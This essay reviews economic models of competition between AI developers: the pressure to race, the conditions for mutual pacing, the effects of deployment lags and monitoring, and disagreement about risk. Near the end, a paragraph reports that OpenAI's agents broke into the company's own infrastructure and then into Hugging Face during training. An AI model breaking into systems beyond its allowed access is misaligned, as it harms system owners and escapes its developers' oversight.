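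Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that holds back from a first strike keeps the peace, at least for the moment, for a payoff of about 0. The damage from war therefore lowers only the payoff from striking first, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI model, holding back does not protect a firm in this way.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the firm doesn't. If the rival would wait, then waiting has a payoff of 0, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. In the example, deploying alone is worse than waiting whenever the loss from a catastrophe is greater than 12.5. It is then a Nash equilibrium for both firms to wait, and also for both to race, as in an assurance game. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that reaches a similar conclusion, that cooperation can be stable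 when the risk is greater than the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the period before a race starts, and that once a race is under way, a firm has to take its rival's acceleration as given.

The disagreement is more about what firms expect of each other than about the mathematics. Tan's comparison also covers only a single moment. He assumes AGI becomes safer the longer firms research safety, but the comparison leaves out what both would gain by waiting and learning.

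A firm that thinks it is safer than its rivals has a further reason to race. Suppose it believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. By its own estimate, getting there first reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth an extra 2 to the firm if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, and an extra 5 if the loss would be 50. The worse the firm thinks a catastrophe would be, the harder it races. Tan applies this to Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each justified being at the frontier partly by the dangers of leaving it to others. They can't all be right that they are the safest, but each could sincerely believe it.

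Sharing AGI's value would make it less urgent to be first. In the example where a catastrophe causes a loss of 20, Tan calculates that the second firm would need to receive 47% of AGI's value for neither firm to deploy before doing so was worthwhile for the two of them together. Smaller shares have little effect. If the second firm received 20%, the value at which firms rush to deploy would rise only from 1.7 to 2.8, still far below the 28 at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two firms together.

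### Breaking the pressure to race into parts

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to calculate how much faster rival firms would develop AI than they would under a common rule. The paper models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three firms each choose what share of their computing power to devote to research into more capable models. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any one firm destroys the value of all three.

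A head start improves a firm's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee a win. If all three firms are level, each has a one-in-three chance. A firm that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance. The prize is half of the total value at stake, and the firms keep the other half whoever wins.

Delay helps in this model because safety researchers learn over time. A year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%. But delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to models that are already dangerous. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a single number, the cumulative hazard. He starts by assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39.

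He then asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard for a firm to accept it. He calls this the firm's hurdle. We can work it out in three steps:

1. Profits that come a month later are worth 0.25% less to the firm.
2. Falling a month behind also worsens the firm's odds of winning the prize, which costs it another 2.5%. The total cost of the delay is therefore 2.75%.
3. Each firm's research creates a third of the danger. If one firm delays by itself, the hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three delayed. For a third of the reduction to be worth 2.75%, the whole reduction has to be 8.25%.

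The firm therefore accepts another month only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0825, which Gan rounds and writes as 8.3% a month. Starting from a 75% chance of catastrophe, a reduction of that size would bring the chance down to about 73%. He divides the hurdle like this:

| Part of the hurdle | Percent a month | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | Later profits are worth less. |
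| Hazard left to others | 0.50 | The firm ignores the safety its delay gives to its two rivals, so discounting weighs three times as much. |
| Contest for the prize | 7.50 | Delay costs the firm 2.5% in lost odds, and this also weighs three times as much. |
| Total | 8.25 | |

Under a common rule, the hurdle for a month's delay is only 0.25%. All the firms slow down together, so no firm's odds of winning change, and the hurdle also reflects the safety that each firm's delay gives the others. Without the rule, racing firms will accept a month's delay only if it does 33 times as much good.

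Racing firms spend half of their computing power on capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed the rule that maximizes their joint profits, they would spend only 0.06% on this research. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. A rule that could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months would lower the chance only to 47%.

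A research share of 0.06% would nearly halt research today. It allows progress in Gan's model only because the supply of computing power doubles every six months whatever the firms do, growing almost 3,000 times over 69 months. Firms in this model could therefore keep buying chips at full speed while slowing their research enormously, so a continued build-up of computing power would not by itself show that a promise to slow down was insincere.

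### The number of firms

Adding firms makes each of them race harder in the main version of Gan's model:

| Number of firms | Hurdle, percent a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

As the number of firms grows, each firm has more rivals to take the prize from and ignores a larger part of the safety that its delay would create. With four firms, the research share reaches the model's maximum, since 5% always goes to safety.

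In this version, the industry's total danger for a given research share is the same however many firms there are. If each new firm instead adds its own danger, firms may do less research as competitors are added. Each firm has a smaller chance of the prize, so the prize matters less compared with the business it would lose in a catastrophe. Total risk still rises with the number of firms in all the cases Gan calculated, from one firm to five, because more firms could cause a catastrophe.

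Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that extra players have the opposite effect. In his model, players take part in an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Polborn also co-developed the model with a critical number of firms, in which extra firms increase the risk, so the difference must come from the assumptions. Because the theory is so unsettled, a merger between two AI companies would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

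Polborn also found that players who value the prize differently all settle on the same level of activity, and that only the most reckless player determines which levels can last. If AI companies behave like this, it may not matter much that most of them are cautious.

### Sharing discoveries

Firms could also lose their reason to race if none could get ahead. Gan imagines an ideal form of open source in which every firm publishes its findings about capability immediately, so all firms work from the same frontier. A firm that does more research then moves every firm forward equally and doesn't improve its own odds of winning the prize. Its research also changes the shared danger and the shared arrival date in the same proportion, so it no longer gives the danger too little weight relative to the benefit. The hurdle falls to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

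Real releases are far from this ideal. Releasing a finished model's weights, as DeepSeek and Alibaba often do, shares much less than immediately publishing everything learned along the way. Firms can keep their most valuable findings private, and a firm that publishes after six months has a six-month head start. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

### What one firm can achieve by slowing down

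A firm that is worried about the race could simply slow down by itself. Gan calculates what would happen if one of the three firms did this and the other two then chose the research share that was best for them:

| Research share of the restrained firm | Research share its rivals choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three firms had to follow the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
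| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One firm's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe, which would otherwise be 75%. But it achieves only 27% to 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to every firm. The firms can't achieve the rest by promising each other to follow the limit, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

When one firm slows down, its rivals may either speed up or slow down too. The slowdown improves each rival's odds of winning. In a race between several firms, this brings those odds closer to 50%, where a head start changes them most, so a further head start becomes more useful. But the rivals also have more to lose from a catastrophe. This second effect is stronger only if the prize is large enough compared with the value each firm keeps regardless of who wins. With two firms, the rival always responds to a small slowdown by slowing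 down too. With three, the rivals do so only if the prize is worth more than three times what each firm keeps, and with four, more than eight times.

This makes Gan less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, who expect competitors to slow down when one firm credibly commits to slowing down, according to UChicago Harris. If rivals respond strongly, a single company could lead the others toward caution, which is close to what Amodei hopes for. In Gan's model, a company that tried this would have to slow down a lot before its rivals slowed much, and they would still do far more research than it did.

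Gan's main example falls exactly on the dividing line, where the prize is worth three times what each firm keeps. At that point, a very small slowdown by one firm has almost no effect on the speed of the others, even though the contest for the prize is what makes them race so hard. Someone trying to detect an arms race by watching how companies respond to small changes in each other's plans might therefore see no response and wrongly conclude that the companies were not racing.

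### Weak points in the models

The 75% risk, the 18-month takeoff and the number of firms come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan uses these judgments only as an illustration. When he assumes a 25% risk instead, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

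At still lower levels of risk, the explanation changes. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates between 5% and 10%, though these aren't directly comparable with the model's because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If the risk at full speed is 10%, firms in the model would devote more than half of their computing power to capability research even if speed did nothing to help them win the prize, because they discount the future and leave some of the danger to others. So people who disagree about the risk of AI should also disagree about why companies move so fast. If a company thinks the risk is low, its speed can be explained without fear of a rival.

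Gan's estimate of the strength of the contest also rests on an assumption. He assumed that racing firms would devote half of their computing power to capability research, then chose the strength that made this their best choice. The 7.5% is the part that discounting and the hazard left to others could not explain. If a head start mattered half as much, the firms would devote only 8% of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would devote 95%. The result therefore depends heavily on the value of a head start, which is still unmeasured.

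The case for pacing also assumes that safety researchers would use the extra months well. If they learned nothing in that time, a delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous models, and neither the racing firms nor a common rule would slow development.

The contest's share of the blame depends on how we do the accounting. The table shows the hurdle, and in brackets the chance of catastrophe, with each of the two forces present or absent:

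| | Firms ignore the danger to others | Firms count the danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps to win the prize | 8.25% (75%) | 2.75% (33%) |
| Speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.75% (12%) | 0.25% (6%) |

If we remove the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule would bring. If we first make firms count the danger to others, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the improvement. Neither order is more correct, because each force makes the other stronger. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement, or 44% if the starting risk is 25%. Both forces matter in the model, so we can't conclude from the 7.5% that competition for the prize causes nine-tenths of the danger. The table also suggests that a policy aimed at either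 force could reduce the risk a great deal, if the risk really is as high as 75%.

The model leaves out customers almost entirely. In it, a firm loses no income when it moves computing power from customers to research, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on that income to pay for their next AI models. Including the income would give firms a reason to do less research now, but also a reason to do more, because better AI models attract customers. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger, so the model can't show whether customers or rivals do more to drive the build-up.

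Gan's firms also choose one research share for the whole takeoff period and can't change it. This seems especially unrealistic because three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. A real firm might race through the safer early stages and slow down near the end, or when it saw a rival slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is also static, since its teams choose once and never coordinate over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two rational firms can watch each other and stop at any moment, and they do stop once the danger has grown large enough compared with the profit from going further.

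## When holding back serves a firm's own interest

In the model from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing AI can never start again. Real companies can pause for a month and resume, and Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), allows for that. Starting from Amodei's call for pacing, they asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. The firms race if the risk is low enough and have good reason to hold back if it is high enough. At risk levels in between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

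### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so it never falls.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently cope with. It rises at a fixed speed, called g in this section, which is between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on what the firms do. While the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk. Once that firm goes above it, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This chance usually rises, and never falls, as the firm moves further above the threshold. The risk continues during a pause, because existing models remain dangerous until the threshold reaches their level.

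Profit depends on both firms' capabilities. If a firm's own capability is A and its rival's is B, it earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where α measures how much its own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms gain when they advance together. With α at 2 and β at 1, profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race. They grow at a rate of 2 for a firm that races while its rival stands still, and the rival's profits shrink at a rate of 1. Development itself costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at a rate r.

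In this model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to others.

The hazard is the chance of disaster per unit of time, and it can rise as racing firms move past the threshold. The effective hazard summarizes it in one number, the constant hazard that would give a firm the same expected profit from a race that starts at the threshold.

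### Three levels of risk

Suppose both firms start on the threshold. If they pace forever, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β) without any risk. If they race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard counts against them. For each unit of current profit, the two futures are worth:

Both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + effective hazard)

Pacing is worth more when the effective hazard exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together.

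A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its own growth falls by (1 − g)α while its rival's progress reduces its profits as much as before. A leader whose rival will race regardless therefore gains from slowing down only when the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. These two amounts divide the model into three regions. The example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which plans are equilibria |
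|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not racing |

A plan covers every position the firms could be in, and it is an equilibrium only if neither firm could do better from any of those positions by changing its plan. The middle region is (1 − g)β wide. If a rival's progress didn't reduce a firm's profits, β would be 0 and the region would vanish, so the coordination problem comes entirely from the harm rivals do to each other's profits.

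The top region is less reassuring than it looks, because Fudenberg and Koh compare two particular plans and don't rule out others. Always racing fails there because a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while. But suppose two firms are exactly level and one races regardless. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm, so the other would lose profit by slowing down without making the world any safer. This is the same cancellation that Tan found, in which the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect the firm's choice. It still matters to a leader, whose own speed determines how dangerous the frontier is.

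### Whether a leader should slow down

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a discount rate of 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, which is in the middle region. The leader is on the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader paces at a speed of 0.5 and the rival races at 1, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, when both have a capability of 0.30. The leader's payoffs, measured against its current rate of profit, are:

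| What the leader does | What happens after the rival catches up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | The rival never catches up | 0.3448 |
| Paces until they are level | Both race | 0.3396 |
| Paces until they are level | Both pace | 0.3699 |

Against a rival committed to racing, slowing down buys a short period of safety and costs the leader its advantage for good, and the trade isn't quite worth it. If the rival will pace after catching up, the leader makes exactly the same sacrifice but gets lasting safety in return. (The payoff of 0.3699 is not in the worked example itself, but it follows from a formula in the appendix.)

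By slowing down, the leader risks losing 1.5% of its payoff but could gain 7.3%. It should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace once they are level.

The required chance depends heavily on the size of the lead. With a lead of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same formula gives 48%. With a lead of more than about 0.29, the leader would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace, because pacing would mean giving up too much. This reverses a result from the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a larger lead made the leader safer. Their leader could use its lead to take precautions and still win, whereas here the follower catches up completely. If American companies really are only a few months apart, that is fairly good news in this model, though bad news in theirs.

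None of these numbers is an estimate for AI. If firms discounted the future at 10% a year, one unit of time in the example would be 30 years, the effective hazard would be 3% a year, and the rival would need six years to catch up.

### What each firm does under pacing

A firm that is behind always races under the pacing plan, because its progress raises its profits and adds no danger until it reaches the frontier. The faster it closes the gap, the sooner both firms can settle into pacing, which also makes the leader more willing to wait.

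The leader's behavior depends on its position relative to a threshold that moves with safety progress. Below the threshold, it races because there is no danger yet. At the threshold, it usually matches the speed of safety progress if it plans to let its rival catch up. Above the threshold, it may pause at once or race a little further first. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, move with it once they reach it, and pause if they are above it.

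But they pause only if safety isn't too far behind. In the example, two evenly matched firms would wait for safety to catch up if they were up to about 0.65 above the threshold. Beyond that they would race forever, because the wait would be long and they would be in danger throughout. Firms that put off pacing for too long may therefore have no reason to start, even though the danger is greater than before.

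This makes the behavior of the company in second place hard to interpret. A follower that moves as fast as it can while the leader slows down may be doing what the pacing plan requires. Until it catches up, observers can't tell from its speed whether it is willing to pace. The leader has to give up its lead entirely, which is in tension with Amodei's hope of influencing the industry from a leading position.

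The assumption that followers add no danger is optimistic. A careless developer with a weaker AI system might do more harm than a careful one with a stronger system, and a leader that waited for its rival would then be less safe than the model implies.

### The threat to start racing again

Two firms pacing side by side could also deter each other from racing. Each would pace as long as both had always paced, and race forever once either had raced. In the example, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm and mutual racing is worth 0.3448, so a firm that broke away would lose about 14% of its value as soon as its rival responded.

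A threat to race works only if carrying it out would make sense. Fudenberg and Koh show that it would if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best reply to a rival that races. Under that condition, the threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms value pacing at least as much as mutual racing.

Still, a permanent race is a harsh punishment for a single breach, and a misunderstanding could set it off. After a breach, both firms would be better off forgiving it and returning to pacing, but a firm that expected forgiveness would have less to fear from cheating.

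Firms that cooperate for profit may also settle on a riskier arrangement than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that when profit grows fast enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. The frontier spends time above the safety threshold on this path, so the public bears more risk. Profit doesn't grow fast enough for this in the numerical example, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that an agreement between two AI companies is safe.

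The firms would accept only a limited amount of risk. A firm can always pause and leave its rival in front, and the rival then has its own profits to protect. Fudenberg and Koh use this to derive a minimum payoff that each firm can secure. No equilibrium can be so dangerous that it leaves the firms with less than that minimum on average. Their ceiling on the probability of disaster applies when safety advances at more than half of racing speed and the discount rate is greater than α.

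### Faster safety research and more patient firms

Pacing firms still grow, and safety progress sets how fast they can do it. When safety research speeds up, they give up less by not racing. To see the effect, suppose that the hazard jumps to 0.3 as soon as capability passes the threshold and stays there:

| Speed of safety progress | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
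| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing, but not racing |

Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, but it doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. If the hazard increases gradually with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous by keeping racing firms closer to the threshold. The first effect is at least as strong, so safety progress still favors pacing on balance. But if the hazard increases slowly enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

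Patience matters only when the hazard grows during a race. A patient firm gives more weight to the later stages, when the danger is greatest. If the firms in the worked example were more patient, with a discount rate of 2 instead of 3, the effective hazard would rise from 0.9 to about 1.12, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium. So a company that needs revenue quickly to satisfy its investors may find pacing unattractive even if it agrees with its rivals about the danger.

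### Why the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler mathematics. In its example of an ordinary nuclear build-up, weapons cost 1 to build and let a country take 2 from a rival that has none. A country that builds alone gains 1, so it is tempted to build even when its rival holds back. The AI version changes that payoff because whoever builds superintelligence first may lose control of it, and would then be no better off than if it had lost the race.

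Suppose that each of two firms gains 10 if it wins, loses 10 if the other wins, and loses 90 if there is a loss of control. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| Chance of losing control | Race while the rival holds back | Both race | Hold back while the rival races | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | Prisoner's dilemma |
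| 10% | 0 | −9 | −18 | On the dividing line |
| 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | Assurance game |

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if the risk of losing control is at least W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss if the winner loses control. A 10% risk is enough if D is 9 times W, and a 1% risk is enough if D is 99 times W. The essay was partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could work for AI only if the chance of doom was well above 50%. That claim holds only if D is no larger than W.

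One reader objected to the assumption that a catastrophe would be much worse than winning would be good, because the winner might shape the whole future by its own values, and that could be as good as a catastrophe would be bad. The same reader doubted that decision-makers think on this scale, but added that someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging may see a delay as a death sentence. The author replied that heads of government don't seem to reason like this, though heads of AI companies might. I think that concession matters, because if executives value winning enough, the assurance game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, and outsiders can't observe how much an executive privately hopes to gain.

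The reader also argued that losing would be less terrible if the rival shared many of the loser's values. The essay's dividing line doesn't depend on how bad losing is, so this doesn't change which game the players are in, except that both may prefer a race when the risk is very low. How bad losing is does affect how much trust restraint requires. With a 20% risk and the payoffs above, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If the loss is 50 instead of 10, that threshold rises to 71%. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore keep a race going even in an assurance game.

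The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a side that joins a race adds no danger of its own. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium at any risk short of certain disaster. The author accepted in the comments that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, mutual restraint could be the only equilibrium over a range of high risks.

Other writers have also questioned whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast isn't clearly in the companies' own interest, however hard they are racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, an effect that a table of simultaneous choices leaves out and Fudenberg and Koh's model includes. For states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds conditions under which both sides prefer a mutual pause but need to coordinate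 on it. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between America and China and arrives at mutual sabotage. These models differ mainly in their assumed payoffs, which nobody has measured, so none of them can show which game the real rivals are in.

### When firms disagree about the risk

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it, but real executives disagree about both. According to the August essay, Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero."

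We can show the effect of disagreement with two level firms that hold different beliefs. One expects a constant hazard of 0.4 above the threshold and the other expects 1.5. All other numbers come from the worked example.

| Outcome | Payoff as the unworried firm sees it | Payoff as the worried firm sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Both race | 0.417 | 0.286 |
| It paces while the other races | 0.294 | 0.222 |

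The unworried firm expects a payoff of at least 0.417 from racing whatever its rival does, so it races, and no threat of renewed racing can deter it. The worried firm then expects 0.286 from racing and 0.222 from pacing, so it races too, even though it believes the hazard is three times the level at which pacing becomes worthwhile. Similarly, in Polborn's model of dangerous technologies, the most reckless player determines how far everyone goes.

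If the worried firm had a lead of 0.1, it could do slightly better by pacing until its rival caught up and then racing, for a payoff of 0.307. That would postpone the danger by 0.2 units of time. An outsider who saw the leader slow down, lose its lead and speed up again might conclude that its caution had been insincere.

Two firms may fail to pace themselves even if both think pacing is worthwhile. Suppose each privately estimates the hazard at 0.55, just above the lower cutoff. Neither can rule out that the other's estimate is 0.45, in which case the other will race. Publishing the evidence behind their estimates could help, because each firm needs to know what its rival believes as well as how large the hazard is.

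### More rivals, and safety research that firms pay for

With more than two firms, a leader that slows down needs every rival to pace after catching up, since a single rival that races would bring back the danger. Against one rival, a 17% chance that it would pace was enough to justify slowing down. If the payoffs stay the same and the rivals decide independently, the required chance rises to 41% for each of two rivals and 70% for each of five. This is only a rough extension of the model, but it is consistent with Gan's finding that one firm's restraint achieves less than a third of what a common rule would.

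The assumption that safety progress has a fixed speed is also unrealistic, because AI companies employ many of the people who do safety research. Pacing would give these companies a commercial reason to employ more. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the value of pacing for each firm from 0.4 to about 0.417. But a firm's rival would gain just as much without paying for the research, so each might leave it to the other.

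Safety researchers may also need more advanced AI models to study, in which case the threshold would rise more slowly while the firms waited. The theoretical model works best if safety research can make progress with the AI models that companies already have.

### Choosing between two equilibria

In the middle region, each firm would be about 16% better off if both paced than if both raced, but the theory doesn't predict which they will do. Firms that have raced for years have some reason to expect each other to continue, and racing is the best reply to that expectation.

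Public calls for restraint give little information about what a company will do, even when they are sincere. If each company wants to hold back as long as the other does, a chief executive could announce a willingness to do so. But a company that intends to race would make the same announcement, because its rival's progress reduces its profits and it wants the rival to slow down.

Two firms that are level on the threshold could start pacing and watch each other's actions. If one raced, the other would notice immediately and race too, having lost almost nothing. In principle, then, level firms need little trust in each other to try pacing, and even the leader in the worked example risked only 1.5% of its payoff. This depends on each firm seeing the other's capability at every moment. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before progress becomes visible, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because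 a firm can build a lead before its rival knows the race has resumed.

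## How hidden progress and monitoring change the choice

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei said he would prefer every developer to slow down, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Fudenberg and Koh quote the remark at the start of *Racing to Ruin*. This is partly because a firm can't react to a breach it hasn't seen. Two equally capable firms needed little trust to try pacing as long as each could always see the other's capability. Real developers have a model for some time before they release it, and during this deployment lag outsiders may not know how strong it is.

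### Racing during the deployment lag

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add to their pacing game a fixed lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. A new model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when its owner deploys it. Both firms start out pacing, with their deployed models exactly on the safety threshold.

If one firm secretly starts to race, its rival keeps pacing for L units of time before it notices. The rival then races too, but at the same speed, so the gap never closes. The first firm keeps a lead of (1 − g)L, where g is the speed of safety progress, and earns extra profit from it until a disaster ends both businesses.

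As before, α is how much a firm's own progress raises its profit and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. The result has three cases:

| Hazard | Can the firms keep pacing? |
|---|---|
| Effective hazard below (1 − g)(α − β) | No, however short the lag |
| Effective hazard at or above that level, and actual hazard always below (1 − g)α | Only if the lag is no longer than a limit, L* |
| Effective hazard at or above (1 − g)α | Yes, however long the lag |

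When the hazard is that high, a firm does not benefit from racing even if its rival never finds out. But mutual racing remains a Nash equilibrium in all three cases.

To illustrate the middle case, take the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and g = 0.5) and suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. Pacing is worth 0.4 per unit of current profit. While the cheating goes unnoticed, the value of the cheat's profits shrinks at a rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4, which combines discounting, its own progress, its rival's progress and the hazard. Once the rival races, the rate rises to 2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

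(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9 = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L)

| Lag | Lead the cheat keeps | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.382 | 0.4 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.4 |

Pacing fails once the lag exceeds about 0.61. This limit would fall to 0.09 with a hazard of 0.6 and rise to 0.87 with a hazard of 0.95. Secrecy therefore undermines pacing most easily when the hazard is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

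If one unit of time were a year, the limit would be about seven months, but the firms would be discounting the future at an implausible 300% a year. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the limit would be about 18 years, but racing would raise a firm's profits by only about 7% a year, which seems far too slow for AI. So we can't use the example to judge whether a real lag of a few months is too long.

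Whether pacing holds depends on how soon the rival learns of the cheating, even if customers have to wait longer for the model. With a deployment lag of 0.8, cheating is worth 0.406 and pacing fails. If an outside evaluator told the rival after 0.3, cheating would be worth 0.382 and pacing would hold. Fudenberg and Koh likewise conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, and they suggest an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organization that tests AI models.

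A model can probably do harm before its owner deploys it, contrary to the assumption in the example. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own infrastructure and then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, apparently while the model behind them was still in training. If internal models are dangerous, secret racing is less profitable than in the example, because the danger starts before the extra profits, but it also exposes the rival to a danger the rival can't see.

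### Stopping first or stopping second

In *Racing to Ruin*, the hidden event is a firm stopping development rather than a breach. Each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good. Only development creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped. The firms keep the profits from what they have already built.

With instant monitoring, the firms solve the problem by reasoning backward. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue only as long as further progress raises its profits faster than the hazard threatens them. Once two level firms reach the point where this is no longer true, either can stop, knowing the other will see it and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the frontier never goes past this point in any equilibrium, and note that the argument extends to more than two firms. But at least one firm still goes as far as a monopolist would.

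When firms are slow to learn of each other's actions, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In the paper's numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, the hazard is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone while the rival never stops is worth 0.74.

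If each firm is certain that the other is rational, both stop in every equilibrium as long as news takes less than 15 units of time to arrive on average. That is a very long delay, since a disaster would strike after one unit on average if they kept racing. With slower news, racing forever becomes an equilibrium too. Even with fast news, each firm would rather stop second, so both may wait before stopping, but the wait gets shorter as monitoring gets faster.

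Doubt about the rival does more harm. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm may be a "crazy type" that never stops. A sane company that thought the danger was small would behave in the same way. If news takes two units of time on average, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
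| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | Stop together at once in one equilibrium. In any other, there is a ceiling on the chance that two rational firms race forever: 24% if trust is 30%, and 4% if trust is 50%. |

The trust needed is so low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the payoffs were less extreme, more trust would be needed.

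Faster monitoring can also make things worse. Here is what happens when each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational:

| Average delay before news of a stop | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| 4 | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
| 1 | Race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 0.2 | Both race forever with a probability of at most 50% |

With a monitoring delay of 4, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped will probably suffer a disaster first, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. With a delay of 1, the risk of waiting for proof is low enough that each firm prefers to wait, and neither stops. With a delay of 0.2, a rational rival responds so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile. Even instant monitoring doesn't help if trust is below about 4.7%.

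Clark concludes that any slowdown will need ways to share and verify information about AI development, as nuclear arms control did. I think this is right if monitoring is fast, but the example shows that a modest improvement in monitoring could remove the only equilibrium in which the firms stop.

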